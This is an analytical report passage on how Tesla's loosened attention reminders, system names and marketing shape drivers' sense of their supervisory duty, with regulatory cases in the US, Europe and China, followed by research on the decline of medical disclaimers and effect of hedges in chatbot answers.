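With only 14 participants, 12 of them men, the study is too small to generalise its percentages to all Tesla owners. The participants were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and the researchers analysed behaviour around reminders, not whole trips. The researchers also didn't vary the reminders, so the study shows how people adapt to one fixed design, but not what happens when a carmaker relaxes it.

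A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist came closer to that test by accident, because software updates arrived partway through and one of them changed the attention reminders. The updates split the 29 volunteers into three groups. IIHS reports that all three groups ate, groomed or used electronics more with the system on than without it. Distraction increased over the month in two groups but not in the group with the new reminders, which was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, and could not say whether the software explained any difference.

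### Looser reminders in Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable paid system. It handles traffic signals and city streets but is still Level 2. NHTSA explicitly excluded FSD from its request for information about the Autopilot recall, and Tesla has since loosened reminders most openly in FSD.

In April 2023, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the company was gradually reducing what he called the steering-wheel "nag" (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Faces More Questions From Feds on Autopilot Safety*, 2023). That year, NHTSA also sent Tesla a special order about an Autopilot setting that let people drive long distances without a prompt to apply torque to the steering wheel (InsideEVs, *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe*).

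In 2025, Tesla relaxed driver monitoring in FSD version 13.2.9, and owners noticed that the car had become more tolerant of brief glances away from the road. Tesla had left the change out of its release notes, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*, and a Tesla vice-president confirmed it only in reply to an owner's post. Musk had told investors that Tesla would "gradually lighten up" on monitoring every few weeks or months, because requiring drivers to pay attention reduced the product's value.

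He also gave a safety argument. When the car warns drivers for adjusting the navigation, he said, they switch FSD off, make the change unassisted and switch it on again, which he considered less safe. His argument is plausible, and the misdirected reminders in the IIHS study show that reminders can bother drivers who are behaving properly. But it supports tolerating a short glance at the navigation, not the goal he described on the same call, a car in which the owner could do anything, "including sleep". That would need a system that no longer requires supervision, and Tesla was relaxing the reminders before it had one.

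In November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was close to letting people text while FSD drove, as Rogelberg reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (2025). On 4 December 2025, an owner pointed out on X that the newest version no longer showed a warning when he used his phone, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk claims new Tesla software permits texting while driving* (2025). When asked whether texting was now possible, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla told drivers in the Model Y manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features.

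Users rarely notice a missing warning and ask the deployer about it in public. This owner had wondered whether the missing warning meant texting was allowed. Anyone who texted after reading the answer was relying on the chief executive's explicit permission, which carried more weight than the manual's conflicting instructions. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Autopilot study, told Rogelberg that encouraging people to multitask invalidates earlier safety assessments, since those assume the driver is still involved.

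### Sleeping drivers and an invitation to the drowsy

CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in 2025 the car also began displaying two new messages when it detects a tired driver. Both appear to be shown during manual driving. One reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." The other appears when the car drifts out of its lane and suggests letting FSD assist.

The drowsiness message recommends FSD, which needs supervision, to a driver the car has just identified as poorly able to supervise it. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, objected to this in a letter to Tesla, writing that the feature implied FSD could operate safely without continuous monitoring. She asked how Tesla reconciled it with manuals that require attention at all times, and cited two Tesla statements from that August, one promising an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention". Tesla's manual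 page *Driver Drowsiness Warning* still makes the driver responsible for staying alert.

A drowsy person may be safer with FSD than steering alone for the next mile, as Tesla could argue. Stopping to rest is safer than either, but a message that offers to help the driver stay focused makes stopping seem less necessary.

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). The videos are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people post what will get attention, some clips may be staged, and a growing number of FSD users would produce more clips even if each driver were as careful as before. They also can't show that looser reminders caused anyone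 to fall asleep, but they do suggest that Tesla's checks sometimes let a driver's attention lapse for far longer than a glance.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the transportation secretary about the videos in September 2026. In the letter, quoted in his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he argued that suggesting driver assistance to an alert person who drifts briefly is "one thing", but urging a drowsy driver to "stay focused with FSD" raises a different safety question. He asked what data NHTSA had collected on inattentive drivers since January 2024, how well it thought the cabin camera worked, and what findings would lead it to declare a defect. Tesla and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla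 Drivers* (2026).

NHTSA was already examining whether FSD detects when conditions such as glare or fog impair its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. A driver who has learned to look up only when the car issues an alert depends completely on that warning.

### Approval before the change

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla can loosen an attention reminder overnight, and NHTSA then has to discover the change, ask questions and, if necessary, establish a defect. In Europe, a Level 2 system must have attention warnings before it reaches the road. UN Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a driver who is not, and make the warnings more urgent if the driver does not respond.

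Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD under this regulation in April 2026, after eighteen months of work and an assessment against more than 400 requirements. Drivers must also pass a tutorial and a quiz. Five more EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate by September. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't compare the reminders European drivers get with the ones Tesla has been loosening in the United States.

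Fixed public limits, like those on hands-off time and lockouts in China's coming standard, would make that comparison easy. Under that standard, a carmaker could still choose a better sensor, but it couldn't extend hands-off time past the limit or remove the lockout.

### Did these drivers infer anything?

A sceptic could say that these drivers didn't infer permission but knowingly broke the rule requiring attention, for the same reasons people break other driving rules, such as a dull road and a phone within reach. Tesla's manuals require attention, the reminders repeat the requirement, and the IIHS volunteers had 90 minutes of training. A driver who nudges the wheel on cue knows that some response is required. The person who was locked out 12 times had seen the message in red and carried on.

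The crash data, the IIHS study and the videos all record behaviour, and habituation, complacency or plain rule-breaking would explain most of it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier survey work in which drivers believed that distracting activities were safer with the system on, which is closer to complacency than to inferring that they had permission.

People can know a rule and still draw conclusions about how seriously it is meant. Most drivers know the speed limit, and many have inferred from experience that they won't be penalized for going a few miles an hour over it. Drivers can draw a similar conclusion about supervision from a reminder that accepts an occasional nudge. One Tesla owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." He evidently knew there was a rule, since he called it a taboo, but he inferred from the car's improvement that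 the rule had lost its force. His remark shows only that at least one driver reasons this way.

The rule drivers are supposed to know is also less clear than the objection assumes. In 2025 Topka cited Tesla manuals that required hands on the wheel when using FSD. A few months later Rogelberg wrote in Fortune that FSD does not require hands on the wheel. If a business reporter and a federal regulator can describe the requirement differently, owners probably do too. Once a car stops reminding them to keep their hands on the wheel, they can easily conclude that doing so is optional. In a survey described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, a substantial share of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they had never received a reminder.

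NHTSA treated Autopilot's controls as defective because the misuse was foreseeable, whether drivers had misunderstood their duty or ignored it, so a carmaker gains little by proving which it was. It has a good case for dropping reminders that interrupt drivers who are watching the road, provided its sensors can identify those drivers. To find out whether it has dropped too many, it needs to measure where drivers look between reminders. Counting reminders isn't enough, because the count falls both when drivers supervise better and when the carmaker lets more inattention pass without a reminder.

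## Naming and advertising a system that still needs a supervisor

Drivers already have some idea of what a car's driving system can do before it first reminds them to watch the road. The idea may come from the system's name, an advertisement, a salesperson or an online video, and if it is wrong, every later reminder has to counter it. Researchers have measured how much names and sales material can shift drivers' expectations, and regulators in several countries have made Tesla change its wording.

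### What people read into a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two Level 2 systems picked at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. Each name got about 800 responses. Interviewers gave only the system's name, not the carmaker, and asked whether various things would be safe to do while the system was running.

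Drivers gave the most permissive answers about Autopilot for every activity. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. Drivers were also much more likely to think they could safely read a book or text with Autopilot. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

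Only the name varied, so the survey is good evidence that the word "Autopilot" changes people's answers, but it's less clear why. Autopilot was probably the most famous of the five names in 2018, and some respondents may have remembered news stories about Teslas. Few of them had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so the survey captured first impressions. They also judged what was safe, which isn't quite the same as judging what the driver was still responsible for.

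The modest names did not produce accurate beliefs either. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, yet drivers were less likely to think hands-free driving was safe with it than with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. A name can make people's first guess about a system better or worse, but they can't learn the system's rules from it.

### One car, two introductions

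The survey couldn't show whether such beliefs affect how people drive. To test this, Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, had 90 people from the Washington, DC area drive on a real motorway. None had used a Level 2 system before. They all drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered, but half learned that the system was called "DriveAssist" and half that it was "AutonoDrive".

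The DriveAssist material emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive material emphasised what the system could do and how much work it saved. Within each group, a third of the drivers read a glossy guide, a third watched a video and a third sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on the road. Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false.

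A lawyer checking the text would miss most of the differences. The driver in the DriveAssist photograph rested her hands in her lap near the wheel, while in the AutonoDrive photograph she was smiling with her hands behind her head. The AutonoDrive narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. During the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

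Afterwards, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The AutonoDrive material had raised drivers' opinion of the system without convincing them that they could stop supervising it. On all eight questions about possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane, AutonoDrive drivers were more confident that the car would avoid a crash without their help. They were also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual.

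The difference also appeared in their driving. In the sampled video, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers, and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. The system allowed both, so these are signs of confidence, not misuse. When the car handed back control without notice, 23% of AutonoDrive drivers and 6% of DriveAssist drivers took more than five seconds to respond. But at the four-second cut-off Singer and Jenness had chosen in advance, the difference was not statistically significant. The researcher in the passenger seat also stepped in when drivers were slow, which makes the groups harder to compare.

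The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the photographs, tone of voice and emphasis changed with it. The most direct evidence comes from a question at the end, when 42% of AutonoDrive drivers said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of DriveAssist drivers. AutonoDrive drivers as a group still overestimated the system, so recognising that a name is an exaggeration may not be enough to correct for it.

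The survey shows that a name alone can change opinions, and the experiment shows that a full sales pitch can change behaviour, but neither shows that a name alone changes how people drive. The pitch's effect looks more like early complacency than a belief that supervision was optional, since nearly everyone still knew that watching was their job. A deployer that asks customers only whether they know they must supervise could therefore get 98% correct answers and still miss the change in behaviour.

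### Do owners learn the truth by driving?

A carmaker might reply that first impressions hardly matter, because owners spend hundreds of hours in the car and soon learn what it can and can't do.

Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control and then used it on three trips over six weeks. One group read an accurate description, another read one that left out potential problems, and a third read one that added problems that didn't exist. The groups' beliefs about the system's abilities tended to converge on the truth, but the group whose description had left out the problems ended up trusting it least. Advertising that leaves out a system's problems may therefore reduce users' trust in it.

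On the real motorway, by contrast, drivers in both groups had become more confident after about half an hour with the system, including about things it couldn't do. In the DriveAssist group, 27% wrongly believed before the drive that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its speed was set too high, and 62% believed it afterwards.

After the drive, the drivers' beliefs about collisions were closer together, with the two groups differing significantly on only three of the eight questions. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers, who had started with the more cautious view, became more confident on five of the eight. The AutonoDrive drivers did not significantly change their answers.

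Singer and Jenness suggest that the difference comes from what people encountered on the road. Their participants drove in dry daylight on a quiet motorway and rarely saw anything that could prove them wrong, so a pleasant trip raised their overall opinion of the system. This is compatible with a study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. Limitations they had learned about in training but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental model of the system.

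Users can learn about frequent failures from experience, but they learn much less about rare ones, which are most of the failures left in a capable system. If a car meets a situation it can't handle at random once every 10,000 miles on average (an invented rate), and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month with the system on, about 55% of such owners would go six months without a failure, and the first one they experience may be a crash.

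People who have owned a car for years surely know more about how it behaves than these volunteers did after half an hour. But a carmaker that relies on this reply needs evidence that its owners' beliefs become more accurate with use. Evidence that owners become more comfortable is not enough, because that could happen whether or not their beliefs became more accurate.

### California's case against Tesla

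California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers and can discipline them for misleading advertising. It accused Tesla of advertising driver assistance as if it were autonomous driving. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the advertisements from May 2021 and lists three objectionable phrases: the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

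Futurism's *Elon Take the Wheel* reports that the DMV made its first allegations in 2022. The DMV itself dates the accusations against Tesla's two licences to November 2023. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla tried to have the case dismissed and failed in June 2024, in a ruling that did not address the merits.

Tesla's main defences were that the DMV had known about both names for years without objecting, that it had told buyers in written disclaimers that they had to supervise, and that the right to free speech protected its wording.

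The regulator's tolerance of the name may bear on fairness to Tesla, but it doesn't make the name clearer to a new buyer. The free speech defence is weaker for advertising than for most other speech, because the US constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. The disclaimers are the most interesting defence, because Tesla did provide them and their wording was correct. Singer and Jenness's experiment is close to a test of this defence. Both groups of drivers got complete and accurate warnings, but the group given the more exciting presentation still overestimated what the car could do.

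Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in Oakland in July 2025. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that such judges hear evidence from both sides, but their proceedings are not full civil trials. In a proposed decision dated 20 November, Cox concluded that Tesla's use of both names was misleading and broke state law. Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license* adds that she found the deception had gone on for years. She recommended suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each.

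On 16 December, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla's factory in Fremont could keep operating. It also gave Tesla time to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect.

Accounts differ on how much time Tesla had. Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) gives 90 days, as did the governor's press office in a post reproduced by the Daily Dot. The DMV said 60 days in December and repeated that figure in February. The dates also fit 60 days, since the sixtieth day after the decision was Saturday 14 February, the Monday was a public holiday, and the DMV announced the outcome on Tuesday the 17th.

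That announcement, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licences. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations, and the DMV accepted the new name. Tesla also sued the state, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Drops Autopilot Name, Sues California Over Advertising Dispute*.

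The case was about what Tesla told buyers, so the decision is not evidence of how anyone drove. The practical lesson for deployers is that accurate small print did not make up for a misleading name. The decision leaves open whether adding one word in brackets is enough to correct such a name. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" combines a claim that the car fully drives itself with a condition that a person must watch it, and a buyer could give more weight to either part.

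### What other regulators objected to

In 2024, when NHTSA closed its investigation of crashes involving inattentive Autopilot drivers, it said the name "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" rather than suggesting driver assistance. It noted that other carmakers generally chose words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the system work together.

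Christopher Hart, a member of the US board that investigates transport accidents, had put the concern more strongly in 2017. Singer and Jenness quote his fear that drivers might conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". That would be the clearest case of inferred permission. This belief seems to be rare, judging by the 6% of telephone respondents who approved of napping, and rarer still among people who have just had instruction. People much more often make the milder error of thinking the car can handle more than it can.

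German authorities objected earlier than American ones. In 2016 the country's vehicle regulator wrote to Tesla demanding that it stop using the "misleading term Autopilot" in advertisements, according to Reuters (2016). A German court ruled in July 2020 that the branding was misleading (Fortune, 2020). Tesla gained a reason to give way in 2026, when it wanted approval for FSD across the European Union.

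By October 2026, eight EU countries allowed the system, and Tesla needed 15 of the 27 to vote in favour before it could offer the system in all of them. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September, and on 6 October his ministry announced that he would support EU-wide approval. It also said Tesla had offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", to make clear that drivers remain fully responsible. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the ministry considered the old name misleading.

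Within days, Tesla changed the name on its websites and in its online owner's manuals in several European countries, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* notes that the change also covers the UK. The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026) reports that Tesla's American site kept the old name. The EU vote, planned for October, slipped to December at the earliest.

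European regulators rejected a name, brackets included, that California had accepted eight months earlier. No published test compares the two names side by side, so it is unclear who was right. Comparing American and European drivers wouldn't settle the question, because any difference in behaviour could have other causes. The European version lacks the most aggressive driving mode, Dutch drivers have to pass a quiz first, and many European owners bought the feature, or heard about it for years, under its old name.

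Tesla had gone through the same process in China in smaller steps. It first sold the system as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and later as "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving". In March 2025 it dropped "FSD", soon after China introduced new rules for connected vehicles, and Electrek thought the timing suggested a link. Tesla also renamed the basic Autopilot package "Basic Assisted Driving". In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". Tesla kept "Intelligent" in the system's name until May 2026, when it switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026). ArenaEV's *Tesla rebrands FSD in China to Tesla Assisted Driving* describes this as the second change made to satisfy the authorities.

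The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for two marketing offences. Under the first, ministers can reserve particular words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses them to promote anything else commits an offence. A list of restricted words is easy to enforce, but a carmaker can obey it and still run an advert showing a driver with her hands behind her head. The second offence covers any commercial communication likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. It could therefore apply to a photograph or a video, though companies will find it harder to predict what counts.

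### A demonstration against its fine print

In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old who uses a Tesla with FSD to run errands and visit her family. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says. In March, Tesla had shared a video of an 87-year-old woman trying the system and added that it "can give you back your freedom". Elon Musk posted that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares these messages with Tesla's support page, which requires the driver to monitor the road and warns that no feature replaces an attentive driver.

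Both the videos and the support page can be accurate. Lois may be an excellent supervisor, and being able to visit her family without waiting for a lift is a real benefit. But the videos encourage others to follow her example, and someone who has given up driving because of poor eyesight or slow reactions may think the car makes up for the loss. The car still needs a supervisor with good eyesight and quick reactions. Brian White, a lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov that such drivers' limitations "make them a poor backup for the software".

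White and the other lawyer she quotes make their living from injury claims, so they have an interest in finding fault, but other evidence supports their view. Researchers at the University of Iowa found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, perhaps because of declining vision or slower reactions. NHTSA is investigating FSD for running red lights, starting from six reported crashes at intersections, four of which caused injuries. Older drivers may therefore be least able to intervene at traffic signals, where FSD has needed intervention.

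The comparison shows a company recommending a product for a condition that makes supervising it harder, as Tesla did when its cars suggested FSD to drowsy drivers. The evidence doesn't show that older drivers are worse off with FSD than without it. The Iowa study didn't involve driver assistance, and if older drivers would otherwise drive unaided, the system might prevent more crashes than it causes. No one has shown what viewers of the videos concluded, either.

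NHTSA had raised a similar objection two years earlier, in a May 2024 email to Tesla. The agency complained that posts from Tesla's X account conflicted with the company's official message that drivers must stay in control. One post was about a person who had used FSD to reach an emergency room during a heart attack. The story ended well, and a viewer could reasonably conclude from it that FSD will drive someone who is in no state to supervise it.

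Marketing of this kind may also have legal consequences. White sees a possible precedent in Benavides v. Tesla, in which a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in 2025 after finding Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash. The case is an imperfect precedent for an advertising claim because Autopilot's design was also at issue, and the size of the award doesn't show how much the jury blamed Tesla's statements to drivers.

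### Checking a name, an advertisement and a post

Lawyers usually check whether each statement in an advertisement is true, and the AutonoDrive guide would have passed that check. A deployer should also check what people will conclude about their own job, and can do this in six steps.

1. **Write down the remaining duty as something a person does.** "The driver remains responsible" is too vague to compare with a photograph. "The driver watches the road for the whole trip and takes over without waiting for a signal" can be compared with one.
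2. **Test the name by itself.** Give it to people who have never used the system, with no other information, and ask what they could safely do while it is running. Give a second group a plainer name. With 200 people in each group, a difference as large as the one between Autopilot and its nearest rival (15 percentage points) would be about three times its standard error, so it would be hard to mistake for chance.
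3. **Watch the advertisement with the sound off.** List what the person at the wheel does with their eyes, hands and feet. If a driver who behaved like that would be neglecting the duty, reshoot the scene.
4. **Ask who the advertisement is for.** If it appeals to people because they are tired, ill, busy or unskilled, check whether those people can still do the supervising.
5. **Apply the same rules to executives and to reposts.** Users have no reason to treat a chief executive's answer as less official than the manual. If a post contradicts the duty, the correction belongs in the same thread, where the people who saw the post are likely to see it.
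6. **Fix the claim before adding a disclaimer.** Then repeat the test, because the new version may mislead in some other way.

In the second step, doing better than the plainer name is not enough, because plainer names can mislead too. Up to a third of drivers thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with systems that had less ambitious names than Autopilot, though most of those systems required hands on the wheel. The deployer should also ask what people think the system can handle, since nearly all the drivers in the AutonoDrive group knew their duty but still overestimated the car.

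Applied to some of the messages above, the check might go like this.

| Message | What a user could conclude | Conflict with the duty | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Full Self-Driving Capability" | The car drives and I don't have to | A Level 2 driver is always driving | A name built on "assist", tested on newcomers |
| Photograph of a driver with her hands behind her head | I'll have plenty of time to take over | The car may hand back control without notice | Hands near the wheel, eyes on the road |
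| Video of a 93-year-old visiting her grandchildren | The car makes up for what I can no longer do | It needs a capable supervisor | Show her watching and correcting the car, and state who shouldn't use it |
| Musk's reply that texting depends on "context of surrounding traffic" | I may text when the road is quiet | The driver must watch in all traffic | "No. The car may not warn you, but you still have to watch the road." |

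Even neutral wording can mislead people about a system. Singer and Jenness recruited volunteers with an advertisement for a technology that controls speed and lane-keeping while the driver touches neither the wheel nor the pedals. The wording was accurate, and they had chosen it carefully to avoid bias. Many people still arrived expecting something closer to Level 3, according to the researchers who met them, and training had to correct this. An advertisement that describes only what the car does leaves readers to guess what the driver does.

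Car buyers also get information from salespeople. Researchers who posed as customers at dealers for six car brands around Boston found that many salespeople described driver assistance inadequately or inaccurately, including systems critical to safety. A deployer that sells through other people also has to check what they tell customers.

The same steps work for AI agents. The name "Auto mode", in Claude Code, describes what happens to the approval requests but doesn't indicate that the user should still review sensitive work. Anthropic's announcement that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked" would fail at the first step because it includes no task for the user. "Most risky actions are blocked, so check anything you can't undo" is about as short and includes one.

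Even a frank name won't stop everyone from turning supervision off. The name of Claude Code's "bypass permissions" mode describes exactly what the mode does, and many people still work with nearly all checks off. They probably understood the name and wanted what the mode offered, and better wording can't do much to change that.

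## Shortening or dropping caveats in chatbot answers

The maker of a chatbot that only gives advice reminds users to check its answers mainly through caveats, because users have no steering wheel to hold or action to approve. By 2025, one common kind of caveat had almost disappeared from answers to medical questions.

### Three kinds of caveat

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers that an occasional dose is usually fine, but regular use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. The deployer can leave the answer as it is or add one of three caveats.

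| Kind of caveat | Sentence added to the answer | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Only the answer |
| Uncertainty about this answer | "I'm not sure this holds for you, because you haven't said whether you have kidney disease." | A reason to doubt this answer, and a fact to supply |
| General limit of the system | "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and I can make mistakes." | An equal reason to doubt every answer |
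| Referral | "Ask a pharmacist before taking it for more than a day or two." | Someone who can check, and a time to ask |

A caveat about the system's general limits is the easiest to add, because it fits any question. Stating uncertainty is only useful if the system has some idea when it is likely to be wrong. The need for a referral depends on the stakes, and the referral is often part of the advice. A chatbot should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, however sure it is of its answer.

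### The fall in medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions from common internet searches to models from five companies, with 100 questions on each of five topics. They also showed image-reading models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They submitted everything three times to each model between February and April 2025. They then used software and manual review to search the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional. They did not count advice to consult a doctor.

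| Model's release year | Text answers with a disclaimer | Rates for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (the only model) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | OpenAI's GPT-4 16.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%; xAI's Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%; Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 7.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%; GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

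The decline is real but less smooth than the yearly averages make it look. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and most of the 2024 figure comes from another, Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the nine models from 2024 are weighted equally, the other eight averaged a little over 1%. The researchers also queried the models through the API, which doesn't return the standing notice that a company's own app may display.

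Even in 2022, early models used disclaimers unevenly across medical topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

For images, the reported average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure is inconsistent with the study's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%. OpenAI's models did stop including disclaimers, going from 34% of mammograms with GPT-4 Turbo to 0% with GPT-4.5.

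Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show that a model drops the disclaimer when it is right. Newer models could be both more accurate and less inclined to add disclaimers, for unrelated reasons. When Sharma and colleagues looked at each image type separately, the correlation was statistically significant only for mammograms. The models included disclaimers somewhat more often with high-risk images than with low-risk ones.

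### Referrals survived

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026), which counted referrals, gives almost the opposite impression. The researchers sent 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025 and graded each of the 908 answers by its strongest caveat, from none, through a general disclaimer, to urgent advice to see a professional. Some form of advice to see a professional appeared in 97% of the answers, and fewer than 1% had no caveat.

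Grok 3 gave no general disclaimers in the first study, but in the second it told users to see a professional, either plainly or urgently, in 89% of its answers. Part of that gap comes from the questions, since the patients in the second study were describing undiagnosed symptoms and asking what to do. But most of it probably comes from the teams counting different kinds of caveat. The claim that chatbots have stopped warning patients is true of general disclaimers but not of advice to see a professional.

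The models in the second study made more urgent referrals for more urgent cases. But the raters judged that 77 of the 227 patients could look after themselves or wait, and three of the four models told most of these patients to see a professional. A patient who is always told to see a professional can't use that advice to distinguish a minor complaint from a serious one.

Later results vary with the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* covers newer models answering questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images, and ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with images. Each model answered only five image questions, so the zeros are weak evidence, but missing disclaimers matter here because a patient would struggle to notice a mistake in the reading of a scan.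 In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, whether a disclaimer appeared depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the complaint.

### Why they disappeared

Companies don't publish how their models' medical disclaimers work, so Sharma and colleagues could not trace the decline to particular design changes. The decline may not have been deliberate, although MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) makes it sound so by describing the companies as having mostly abandoned a once-standard practice. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of sample answers, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people who give such ratings are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that this training pushes models towards confident wording, probably because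 such wording seems more helpful. Caveats could therefore become rarer from one model to the next without anyone choosing to remove them.

Users who take a missing disclaimer to mean that the company now judges its answers safe may be wrong, because the omission could be a side effect of training rather than a decision. OpenAI's terms of use also still include the general caveat.

### Experiments with "I'm not sure"

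The best evidence that a caveat can change what people do comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. One group saw only answers without caveats. For two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a caveat, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

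| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

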